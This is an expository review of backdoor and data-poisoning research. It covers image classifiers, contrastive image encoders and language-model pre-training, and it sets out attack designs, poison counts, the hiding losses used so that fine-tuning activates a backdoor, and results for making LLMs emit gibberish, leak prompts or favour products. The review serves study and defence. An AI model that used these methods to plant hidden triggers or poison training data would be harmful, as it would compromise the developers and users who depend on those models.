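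Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate how strong the trigger must be at each poison rate. They compare a linear classifier with a "quadratic neuron", which adds one squared term and so can learn to detect the trigger. For a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the required strength α depends on the poison rate π as follows:

- linear classifier: α ∝ π^(−1/2)
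- quadratic neuron: α ∝ π^(−1/4).

Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger 10 times as strong against the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the neuron. If the best clean linear classifier separates two classes with 97.7% accuracy, the paper's formula puts the trigger needed for 90% attack success at about 23 times the natural variation in the trigger's direction when the attacker poisons 1% of the source class, and at about 230 times at 0.01%. Even the larger trigger is faint where the data hardly vary, as in a nearly unused pixel.

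In both models, average clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², because the poison shifts the two classes' margins by opposite amounts and the effects on accuracy cancel. Accuracy on a single class can change more, as it did for the speed-limit signs in *BadNets*.

This model does not fully explain why a fixed number of poison samples might be enough. It assumes unlimited data, so it includes only the poison rate, not the count. It therefore predicts that the same number of poison samples would need a stronger trigger in a dataset 100 times as large. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports no such requirement for language models.

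Strengthening the trigger in the training data helps the attacker only up to a point. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, fixed the trigger's strength at test time and varied it in training. In their theory, which covers linear classifiers with about as many dimensions as samples, attack success rises to a peak and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger, while clean accuracy keeps rising. Strongly marked samples are so easy to fit that they change the weights little. In the pixel example, if a training pixel could have brightness 10, a weight of 0.6 would be enough to add 6 to the score, but a test image whose pixel had brightness 1 would then gain only 0.6.

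Flynn and colleagues saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18 network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with a 2-by-2-pixel corner trigger and a 5% poison rate. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that larger triggers are better, but in their analysis the trigger is equally strong in training and at test time.

### What a clean test can measure

A small loss of clean accuracy is useful to a defender only if a test can pick it up. On N randomly drawn images, a model with true accuracy p has a measured accuracy with standard error

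√( p(1 − p) / N ).

For N = 10,000, the size of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, this gives:

| True accuracy | Standard error (points) | 95% range (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.30 | ±0.59 |
| 95% | 0.22 | ±0.43 |
| 99.5% | 0.07 | ±0.14 |

With a trustworthy baseline, a tester could detect the one-point loss from the example in which clean images use the corner pixel. A loss of 0.1 points at 95% accuracy would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Reducing the uncertainty to ±0.1 points would take about 180,000 images. Testing a clean model and a suspect model on the same images reduces the uncertainty, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 1% of 10,000 images, that difference is uncertain by about ±0.2 points. But the developer may have no clean model, and retraining with a different random start also changes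 accuracy slightly.

If a model classifies all 10,000 test images correctly, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.03%, but only on inputs from the same source as the test images. If no test image has a lit corner, a model with w_c = 0 and one with w_c = 1,000 both pass, however large the test is. Even if one natural image in a million had the trigger, a test of 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of including one, and a single wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

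A tester could add marks to a digit image on purpose. Lighting each of its 784 pixels in turn is easy, but there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five of them, even ignoring shades of grey.

### Triggers and natural features

A developer who holds the training data can search it for the trigger instead. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can do this reliably without assumptions about the data or the attack, because a trigger is just another feature that predicts a label. They pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat was added to an image of another class. A dataset could plausibly contain cats in hats, so an algorithm that sees only the images and labels cannot tell that the hat is an attack.

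Some triggers arise without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet classify the photograph as "tennis ball".

These demonstrations make a good case against a universal detector, but they don't formally prove that one is impossible. Particular triggers can still be conspicuous, and a developer may have other evidence, such as where an image came from. Khaddaj and colleagues also point out that existing defences all rest on some assumption an attacker can try to violate, for example that the trigger is small or that poisoned samples form a separate cluster inside the network.

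Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. If g(k) is the model's average performance on images with a feature when k training images contain it, the strength of the feature is

g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more example. Under this assumption, and if a linear approximation of the training process is accurate enough, they prove that solving a certain optimisation problem identifies exactly the poisoned samples. If some natural feature were stronger, they argue, it would itself make a better trigger.

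Estimating these strengths took 100,000 training runs on random subsets of CIFAR-10, which would be infeasible for pre-training. The measure can also miss an attack that has too many poisoned samples. In one test with a 5% poison rate, random halves of the dataset contained so many poisoned samples that one more made no difference, so the estimated strength was close to zero. The researchers had to use smaller subsets to find the trigger.

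### Undetectable backdoors need a malicious trainer

The strongest impossibility results apply to someone who inspects the finished model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key with which it can slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it. The paper gives two kinds of construction for such backdoors, both secure under standard cryptographic assumptions.

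If the bank can only query the model, the company can use digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, to add a backdoor to any classifier. Roughly, the altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered and original models differ.

Even if the bank can also read every weight, the company can hide a backdoor in certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but draws the random numbers from a specially built distribution. Telling these numbers from ones drawn as agreed would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

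In both cases, the attacker trains the model. Someone who controls only a web page cannot insert a signature checker or choose the random numbers, so these theorems do not show that poisoned data can create an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that an inspector with full access could probably detect data poisoning, since existing methods can find the statistical traces it leaves.

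Later work has strengthened the results in the trainer's favor, but only under certain conditions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 construction for readable weights covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and that extending it to arbitrary networks requires a form of program scrambling that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink distances. The honest and altered models are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help tell them apart. But this backdoor makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which is different from a trigger that sends any image to a target class.

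By contrast, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who work through labels alone cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. If ordinary training can learn the trigger rule from a set of labelled samples, a defender with equally many labelled samples can run the same training and learn it too. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together when the secret rule was simple, and both stayed at chance level when it was cryptographically hard.

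The proof assumes the defender has examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor, but someone checking a model for an unknown trigger does not have them. Kaneko also limits the claim to reconstructing a rule, not detecting that one exists, and excludes attacks such as *Sleeper Agent* that optimise the poisoned inputs themselves.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) builds on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two answers. The chance that any of the three steps goes wrong is at most 45%, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer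 almost always gives the right sum.

The same method works on a model whose correct answers follow a nearly linear rule f, because linear functions satisfy f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u). Instead of the suspicious input x, the defender gives the model randomised inputs that look like ordinary data and are unlikely to carry the trigger. The paper proves versions of this for rules close to linear or polynomial functions, and for another class that includes shallow decision trees. The method sets no limit on how malicious the model can be, and the defender needs no access to its weights. It does assume that the true labels follow one of these simple rules, which nobody has shown for the labels of photographs.

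Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who tries to detect the trigger when it arrives. Here too the attacker changes the function directly instead of poisoning data, altering it on one randomly chosen input and almost nowhere else. They prove that if a class of functions is efficiently learnable, a defender can also detect the trigger efficiently, and that for some classes, such as decision trees of moderate size, detection is easier than learning. For general programs of moderate size, efficient defence is impossible under a cryptographic assumption.

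## Experiments on pre-trained image encoders

In the experiments on labelled images, the attacker could put the target label in the training data. In pre-training, the attacker can only move triggered images to a chosen place in embedding space, and the attack works if the downstream classifier later assigns that place to the target class.

Researchers have tested backdoor attacks on encoders trained with captions and on encoders trained on images alone. Some attacks need only poisoned data, while others require the attacker to run the training.

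### How a caption can move an image

CLIP trains an image encoder f and a text encoder g at the same time. Take a batch of N images a₁, …, a_N with captions b₁, …, b_N, and let

s_ij = ⟨f(a_i), g(b_j)⟩

be the inner product of the embeddings of image i and caption j, which is large when the two embeddings point the same way. Training raises s_ii, the score of each matching pair, relative to the scores of the mismatched pairs. The usual loss for image i is

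−log( exp(s_ii / T) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / T) ),

where T controls how sharply the loss separates the right caption from the wrong ones. A second term does the same for each caption, comparing it with every image in the batch. Carlini and Terzis used batches of 1,024, so each image had one right caption and 1,023 wrong ones.

To plant a backdoor, they added the patch to various ordinary images and paired each with a caption about the target class. They found these captions by searching the training set for the class name. Most of the captions fit the class well, but some fit badly (a search for "basketball" also finds a caption about a hoop on the side of a house).

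Training can reduce the loss on such a pair by changing f, which moves the patched image towards the caption, or by changing g, which moves the caption towards the image. The attacker needs f to change, because the backdoor is supposed to work on images. If every poisoned image had the same caption, training could move that one caption and leave f almost unchanged, so Carlini and Terzis used many different captions. Moving all of them would be harder, partly because clean pictures of basketballs limit how far similar captions can move, whereas f can fit all the poisoned pairs by learning a single response to the patch. This argument is only about which solution is simpler, and training may still change both encoders to some extent.

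### 300 images among 3 million

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch for 30 epochs on the 3 million captioned images of Conceptual Captions. The attacker could tamper only with the training data. The trigger patch covered 16 by 16 pixels in the upper left corner of a 224-by-224 image, about 0.5% of its area. They trained 32 models at each of three poison rates: 0.005% (150 images), 0.01% (300 images) and 0.05% (1,500 images). This took about 10,000 GPU-hours.

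With 300 poisoned images, only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned image. The attack success rate was still about 50% in zero-shot classification, which uses written class descriptions instead of a trained classifier. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would put a triggered image in the target class 0.1% of the time. None of the backdoored models had a statistically significant loss of zero-shot accuracy on clean images.

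A linear classifier trained on the embeddings sometimes resisted a backdoor that worked in zero-shot classification. Carlini and Terzis do not explain why. One possible reason is that the poison moves triggered images towards captions, and zero-shot classification compares images with captions. A linear classifier learns from the embeddings of real pictures of the target class, which may lie elsewhere in the embedding space.

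### The backdoor z-score

Training 32 models per setting was too expensive for further experiments, so Carlini and Terzis devised a measure that varies less from one model to the next. The backdoor z-score compares how similar two random images u and v are with and without the trigger:

z = ( mean ⟨f(u ⊕ τ), f(v ⊕ τ)⟩ − mean ⟨f(u), f(v)⟩ ) / SD ⟨f(u), f(v)⟩.

SD is the standard deviation of the similarity between random pairs of clean images. The formula printed in the paper divides by the variance instead, but the paper's text describes the score in standard deviations, and the reported numbers are consistent with that. Two clean images typically had a similarity of about 0.1, and two triggered images had 0.78 at a poison rate of 0.01%. Carlini and Terzis describe this difference of 0.68 as five standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.14. Dividing by the variance would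 give a score of about 37, but their reported scores are below 6.

They also found that images with more similar embeddings are more likely to belong to the same class, and they treat the z-score as a direct measure of attack success. However, the formula does not include the target class. An encoder that moved all triggered images to the same place, but not to the target class, would still get a high z-score. A high score is therefore good evidence that the encoder has learned to respond to the trigger, but weaker evidence that it responds as the attacker wanted.

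### Patch size, dataset size and model size

All of the following results are z-scores, with eight models per setting.

With 75 poisoned images, a 2-by-2-pixel patch did not work, but a 4-by-4 patch covering only 0.03% of the image did. The effect grew with patch size up to 16 by 16 pixels, then levelled off and possibly declined at 32 by 32.

The best way to place the patch depended on the number of poisoned images. With 75 poisoned images, a patch that was always in the same corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while randomly placed patches gave a score near zero. Above about 300 images, random placement was much more effective than the fixed corner, and the backdoor worked wherever the patch appeared at test time. A model apparently needs more examples to learn that the position doesn't matter.

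To study the effect of dataset size, Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned images fixed and removed clean ones. With 300 poisoned images, the z-score was about the same for every dataset from 50,000 to 3 million samples, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. This supports the view that the poison count matters more than the rate. With 75 poisoned images, the attack was equally strong up to 1 million samples but weakened at 2 million and 3 million. The attacker therefore seems to need a minimum number of poisoned images, which may rise as the dataset grows.

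The results of their targeted poisoning attack call for similar caution. The attack's success rate was 40% with three poisoned samples among 3 million, but only 20% with 15 among the 15 million images of another dataset, YFCC. Success halved even though the share of poisoned samples was the same, but the datasets differ in more than size, so this comparison is only suggestive. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million pairs, more than 100 times as many as Conceptual Captions has, and these experiments don't show whether 300 poisoned images would still be enough at that scale.

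Larger models were easier to backdoor. Models with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. With 5 million parameters, z-scores ranged from 0.3 to 5.4 across training runs. With 30 million parameters, they were always between 5.1 and 5.9. This fits the theory that a backdoor needs spare capacity, and it is a problem for defenders because developers usually want larger models.

### Random crops instead of captions

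Many image encoders train without text. In image-only contrastive learning, the training program cuts two random rectangles from each picture, resizes them, often changes their colours or blurs them, and treats them as a matching pair. The encoder learns to give both crops similar embeddings, even if one shows a dog's head and the other its tail. Common versions include MoCo v2 and SimCLR, which also push the embeddings of crops from different pictures apart, and BYOL and SimSiam, which use only matching pairs.

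Without captions, the attacker has to connect the trigger to the target class inside a single picture. In 2022, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues published an early attack that does this by pasting the trigger onto pictures of the target class, which requires only the ability to poison the training data. The encoder is trained to match two crops of the same picture. If the target class is dogs, the encoder can match the crops by their dog features, largely without using the trigger. The simplest clean-label attack on classifiers has a similar weakness.

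*Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces CorruptEncoder, which also needs only data but uses images designed to make the crops more useful to the attacker. The attack cuts an object of the target class out of a photograph and pastes it onto an unrelated background, with the trigger beside it. When training takes two crops of this image, sometimes one contains only the object and the other contains the trigger but no part of the object. Training treats these crops as a match and moves the trigger's embedding towards the object's.

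The attacker arranges each picture to make this happen as often as possible. For square crops with side s, let p₁(s) be the probability that a crop lies inside the object and p₂(s) the probability that a crop contains the whole trigger without touching the object. The attacker wants to maximise

p = (1/S) ∫ p₁(s) p₂(s) ds,

where S is the largest possible crop. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that the object should be in a corner and the trigger in the middle of the remaining space. For objects and triggers side by side, the background should be exactly as tall as the object and, according to numerical calculations, about twice as wide.

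Even the best arrangement only occasionally produces a useful pair of crops. Suppose the object fills the left half of a picture 200 pixels wide and 100 high, and a 40-by-40-pixel trigger sits in the middle of the right half. The formula gives p ≈ 1.1%, or about 2.2% if the crops can come in either order. Over 300 passes through the data, one poisoned picture would produce six or seven useful pairs, and 650 pictures would produce about 4,000.

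Zhang, Liu and colleagues added 650 poisoned pictures, a rate of 0.5%, to a dataset with 100 ImageNet classes. They pre-trained with MoCo v2, using a trigger of 40 by 40 random pixels and only three pictures of the target class. They then built a linear classifier for each downstream task. The table compares CorruptEncoder with their own run of the pasted-trigger attack, in percentages.

| Downstream task | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, CorruptEncoder | Attack success, pasted trigger | Attack success, CorruptEncoder |
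|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 100 ImageNet classes | 69.3 | 69.6 | 5.5 | 96.2 |
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 60.8 | 61.2 | 14.3 | 89.9 |
| Pet breeds | 55.8 | 56.9 | 4.6 | 72.1 |
| Flower species | 70.8 | 69.7 | 1 | 89 |

Three of the four tasks had different classes from those in pre-training, and the backdoor still worked on them. But the attacker needed to know the target class, and took the three pictures from the downstream task's test set.

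A further test supports the cropping explanation. On the 100 other ImageNet classes, training without random cropping lowered the attack success rate from 89.9% to 2%. Removing the other random changes, such as blurring, lowered it only to 69.3%. But this kind of training also needs cropping to be useful, and clean accuracy fell to 31.1% without it.

The attack can still fail if the downstream classifier misclassifies the pasted object, because the trigger then leads to the wrong class. An improved version, CorruptEncoder+, therefore uses 130 of the 650 poisoned pictures to link the object with other examples of the target class. This raised attack success on the same task from 89.9% to 97.8%.

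### Teaching the encoder to ignore the rest of the picture

At test time the trigger appears on a picture of something else, say a panda, and the panda may influence the embedding more than the trigger does. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, argue that earlier data-only attacks neglected this. They took their idea from BadEncoder, a 2022 attack by Jia, Liu and Gong that requires control of training. The BadEncoder attacker starts with a clean encoder and retrains it with an added loss that pulls triggered pictures of all kinds towards pictures of the target class:

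1 − cos( f(x ⊕ τ), f(r) ),

where x is an unrelated picture and r is a picture of the target class. Other terms keep the embeddings of clean pictures close to what they were, which preserves clean accuracy.

Let u be the embedding of r, scaled to length 1, and v the embedding of the triggered picture. Split v into a part of length α along u and a remainder v⊥ at right angles to it. Then

cos(v, u) = α / √(α² + ‖v⊥‖²).

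The cosine depends only on the ratio of ‖v⊥‖ to α. If α = 1 and ‖v⊥‖ = 2, the cosine is 0.45. Doubling α or halving ‖v⊥‖ raises it to 0.71. Training can therefore improve the match by strengthening the target class in the embedding or by removing traces of the panda, and the BadEncoder loss encourages both.

Noisy Alignment imitates this with data alone. Each poisoned image places a picture of the target class beside an unrelated picture with the trigger in its centre. When one crop falls in each half, the encoder has to match the target class with a triggered picture of a panda, a tree or a butterfly. The unrelated content varies between poisoned images, so the encoder does best by ignoring it. Chen, Gui and colleagues show that, for pictures of equal size, the best layout leaves no gap between the two.

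They poisoned about 650 pictures, again 0.5%, in a dataset with 100 ImageNet classes, using a trigger of 50 by 50 pixels. They then trained a linear classifier on the frozen encoder. The table shows attack success rates in per cent from their own runs of all four attacks. The last row shows the clean accuracy of the Noisy Alignment encoders.

| Attack | Attacker controls | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
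|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted trigger | Data | 50.9 | 70.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 |
| CorruptEncoder+ | Data | 55.1 | 20.4 | 26.1 | 42.1 |
| Noisy Alignment | Data | 84.8 | 71.4 | 97.1 | 64.8 |
| BadEncoder | Training | 97.1 | 98.4 | 94.2 | 95.1 |
| *Clean accuracy, Noisy Alignment* | | 68.3 | 79.2 | 66.5 | 70.1 |

Chen, Gui and colleagues report that all the data-only attacks left clean accuracy close to that of a clean encoder. With BYOL, however, clean accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 80.3% depending on the attack, so some attacks may have lowered it.

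Controlling training clearly helps the attacker on ImageNet, but BadEncoder's success rate is not a strict upper limit for data poisoning. On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment succeeded 72.6% to 85.6% of the time and did better than BadEncoder with three of the four training methods. The paper gives the poison rate in that test as 0.5%, but its figure of about 2,500 poisoned pictures would be 5% of CIFAR-10's training set.

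Noisy Alignment needs a larger trigger than the captioned attack did. With MoCo v2, Chen, Gui and colleagues found an attack success rate of 84.8% with a 50-by-50-pixel trigger, 53.4% with 30 by 30 pixels, and only 0.2% with 10 by 10. The success rate stayed above 50% when they lowered the poison rate to 0.2%. The attack also worked fairly well on a downstream task with 100 different ImageNet classes, with success rates of 77.1% for MoCo v2 and 84.3% for SimSiam.

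The same idea works with captions. Chen, Gui and colleagues trained CLIP on 50,000 captioned images, 250 of which (0.5%) were triggered pictures with captions about the target class. The attack succeeded on every test image when the triggered pictures showed unrelated things, and on 87.1% when they showed the target class itself. Carlini and Terzis's use of arbitrary images was therefore both convenient and a good choice. However, the encoders were poor, and one trained from scratch for 50 passes had a clean accuracy of only 16.2%, with an attack success rate of 93.1%.

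### Why the published success rates disagree

The two sets of experiments give very different figures for similar attacks. With MoCo v2, the pasted trigger succeeded 5.5% of the time for Zhang, Liu and colleagues and 50.9% of the time for Chen, Gui and colleagues. CorruptEncoder succeeded 96.2% of the time in the first set, but its improved version, CorruptEncoder+, succeeded only 55.1% of the time in the second. The ranking of the attacks also depends on the training method, since with BYOL the older pasted trigger did far better than CorruptEncoder+.

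The two groups used different ImageNet classes, triggers and target classes, any of which might have affected their results. The length of training probably matters too. Chen, Gui and colleagues trained for 300 passes and measured success at the end. When they tracked CorruptEncoder during training, its success rate reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes, then often declined. They conjecture that later training spreads embeddings more evenly, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. The decline shows that an encoder can partly lose a backdoor while the poisoned pictures are still in its training data, so a success rate from a short run may overstate the danger in a longer one.

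The dataset also affects whether contrastive learning is more vulnerable than ordinary supervised classification. When Chen, Gui and colleagues trained a supervised classifier on the ImageNet pictures with pasted triggers, the attack succeeded 24.8% of the time, less than with any of the four contrastive methods. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 80.9% of the time, more than with any of the contrastive methods (40.1% to 69.2%).

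### Triggers too faint to see

A colourful 50-by-50-pixel square is easy to notice, but fainter triggers are harder to implant through contrastive learning, because training teaches the encoder to ignore small changes in colour, brightness and sharpness. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) states the extreme case as a theorem. If an encoder f gives an image x and all its randomly altered versions exactly the same embedding, and the trigger τ is one of those alterations, then f(x ⊕ τ) = f(x) and no backdoor is possible.

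CTRL is a data-only attack that hides a faint pattern in a picture's frequencies. When Chen, Gui and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the ImageNet pictures with it, the attack succeeded at most 4.7% of the time, with clean accuracy of 65.6–76.3%. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 11.2–22.0% with random blurring and 40.1–81.1% without it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by designing a trigger that differs from the random changes used in training. A small network alters each picture, and they train it with three aims:

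- the altered picture should differ in hue, saturation and brightness from the randomly changed versions
- it should still look almost identical to the original
- its embedding should be close to that of the target class.

They train this network and the encoder in alternation, so the attacker needs control of training, as in BadEncoder. The attacker starts with a trained clean encoder, and there is no poison rate in the usual sense. In six tests of transfer between small image datasets, attack success averaged 99.1% and clean accuracy averaged 73.1%, against 73.0% for clean encoders. WaNet, an existing trigger that slightly warps the picture, averaged 10.9% attack success under the same conditions. On an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet, the new attack's success rate averaged 98.7%, with clean accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 83.6% for the clean encoder.

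These figures are weak evidence about poisoned web pages because the attacker adjusted the encoder to the trigger directly. Another attack, BLTO, trains a network to generate triggers but after that only needs to poison data. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Chen, Gui and colleagues, it succeeded about 99% of the time, with clean accuracy of 70.3% to 82.6%. But the same triggers fooled clean encoders 80% to 90% of the time, because they contained strong features of the target class. Most of BLTO's success on that dataset therefore came from adversarial examples, not from a backdoor. An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless researchers also test the trigger on a clean encoder.

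### Backdoors that appear after fine-tuning

Most of these tests keep the encoder fixed and train only a classifier on top of it. But many users fine-tune the whole encoder on their own data, which can erase a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the success rate of one earlier attack, Latent Backdoor, fell from 99% to 0% when the user retrained every layer.

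They designed an attack for this situation. The attacker publishes a pre-trained encoder in which the trigger has no visible effect, and the user's own fine-tuning on clean data activates the backdoor. The attacker needs a small dataset similar to the user's and full control of the encoder's training before release, but has no access to the user's data or fine-tuning. The attack has three stages.

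1. **Choosing the trigger.** The attacker fine-tunes ten copies of the encoder to imitate what the user might do. The attacker then searches for a faint pattern that sends pictures to the target class in these copies but not in the original encoder. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.
2. **Poisoning.** The attacker trains the encoder on the expected downstream task, with the trigger and the target label on 5% of the examples. Extra loss terms keep the encoder close to the original.
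3. **Hiding.** The attacker trains it further to stop the trigger from working. If z_t is the model's score for the target class on a triggered picture and z_k is its score for class k, the added loss is max(0, 2 + z_t − max z_k), with the inner maximum over all other classes. It reaches zero when some other class leads the target by at least 2.

The table gives percentages, averaged over five runs.

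| Encoder and downstream task | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, house numbers (10 classes) | 7.2 | 54.1 | 97.4 |
| ResNet-50, aerial scenes (45 classes) | 0.01 | 87.1 | 92.9 |
| CLIP, aerial scenes (45 classes) | 6.1 | 60.4 | 95.1 |
| ResNet-50, tumour images (2 classes) | 57.6 | 97.8 | 99.2 |
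| CLIP, tumour images (2 classes) | 12.9 | 73.3 | 99.3 |

The rates after fine-tuning are strong evidence that a backdoor can survive retraining of the whole encoder. The low rates before fine-tuning are weak evidence that the backdoor is well hidden, because at that stage the ResNet-50 model classified only 2.1% of clean aerial scenes correctly, about the same as guessing, so it had no working classifier for the trigger to mislead. Two standard detectors provide better evidence, since they flagged none of the five released ResNet-50 encoders, although a detector made for CLIP flagged all five CLIP models.

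The success rates for tumour images also need care, because about half of the triggered pictures already belong to the target class. Jin and colleagues also report a stricter "flip rate", which counts only pictures from other classes that the model does not assign to the target until the trigger appears. On images from a hospital that the user's data did not include, the ResNet-50 model had an attack success rate of 91.9% but a flip rate of 71.8%.

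The attacker designs the trigger to fool fine-tuned models, so some of the attack's success could come from the trigger alone, as with BLTO. But this is probably not the main reason it works. In an experiment on aerial scenes, Jin and colleagues added clean, correctly labelled versions of all the poisoned pictures to the user's fine-tuning data, and the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 0%. That drop would be surprising if the trigger could fool the model without the planted association.

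Learning the downstream task during poisoning seems to help the backdoor survive fine-tuning. Among saved versions of the encoder with similarly strong backdoors, those that had learned the task better tended to keep more of the backdoor afterward (a correlation of 0.54). Jin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor then uses the same features as the task, so fine-tuning is less likely to overwrite them. Learning the task is not enough on its own, since an older attack, Hibernated Backdoor, reached 68% clean accuracy on the aerial scenes before release but had a success rate of only 12.3% after fine-tuning. Survival also depends on the trigger. Fixed patterns such as random noise worked during poisoning but mostly stopped working after fine-tuning.

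The attacker also has to predict the task fairly closely. Encoders poisoned with one set of aerial photographs kept their backdoors when the user fine-tuned them on a different set, with flip rates of 87.5% for ResNet-50 and 48.9% for CLIP. But when the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the flip rate was 0.04%, even though both datasets have the same ten classes.

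Someone who only contributes pre-training data could not carry out this attack, because its poisoning and hiding stages both use special training losses. The attack mainly threatens people who download an encoder from a publisher they have no reason to trust. Even if a suspected trigger does nothing in the downloaded encoder, these users would need to test it again after fine-tuning.

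## Experiments on language-model pre-training

A text trigger can be any string, such as a nonsense word, and the attacker can aim for any output. A language model has no target class, so researchers must decide for each behaviour what counts as success. As with images, the question is whether a few poisoned samples can plant a backdoor.

Three studies tested backdoor poisoning by pre-training language models from scratch on text with poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers put these documents directly into the corpus, whereas a real attacker's text would first have to survive web crawling and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines that step.

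Developers turn a pre-trained language model into a chatbot through post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Many then use preference training, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) treats persistence through post-training and attack success as separate measures, because an attack can do well on one and badly on the other.

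### Four behaviours at a 0.1% poison rate

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained the open model OLMo in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo dataset, and 0.1% of those tokens were poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated conversations with an assistant, in formats that differed from the one the models later learned. After fine-tuning and DPO on clean data, the researchers tested separate models for each of four attack goals.

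| Attacker's goal | Trigger? | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeat the prompt, which may hold private instructions | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favour one product or false fact over another | No | Consistent lean towards the attacker's choice |

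The last attack is not a backdoor, since it affects everyone who asks about the topic.

The results of the gibberish attack are the closest to those with pixel triggers. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, was above 100. Without the trigger, poisoned and clean models were indistinguishable on this measure.

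The failure of the harmful-request attack is harder to interpret. The trigger still changed the models' behaviour, often making their answers incoherent. The clean 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo, so these models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. A more capable model might learn the behaviour properly.

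Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack at lower poison rates. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and still clearly worked at 0.001%, or 1 million poisoned tokens. But they trained every model on the same amount of text, so these runs can't show whether the poison rate or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

### The same 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model was thus trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or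 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

The trigger was again meant to make the models produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 test excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were too few for the attack to succeed at any size. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

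These end results alone do not rule out a slow increase in the number needed, say from 110 to 240 documents, because the researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250. The learning curves are better evidence, and Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published them in its own account. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to respond to the trigger after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million-parameter model after 150 to 250. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text they are trained on. The smallest model began to respond after about the same number of poisoned documents when its corpus was half or twice as large.

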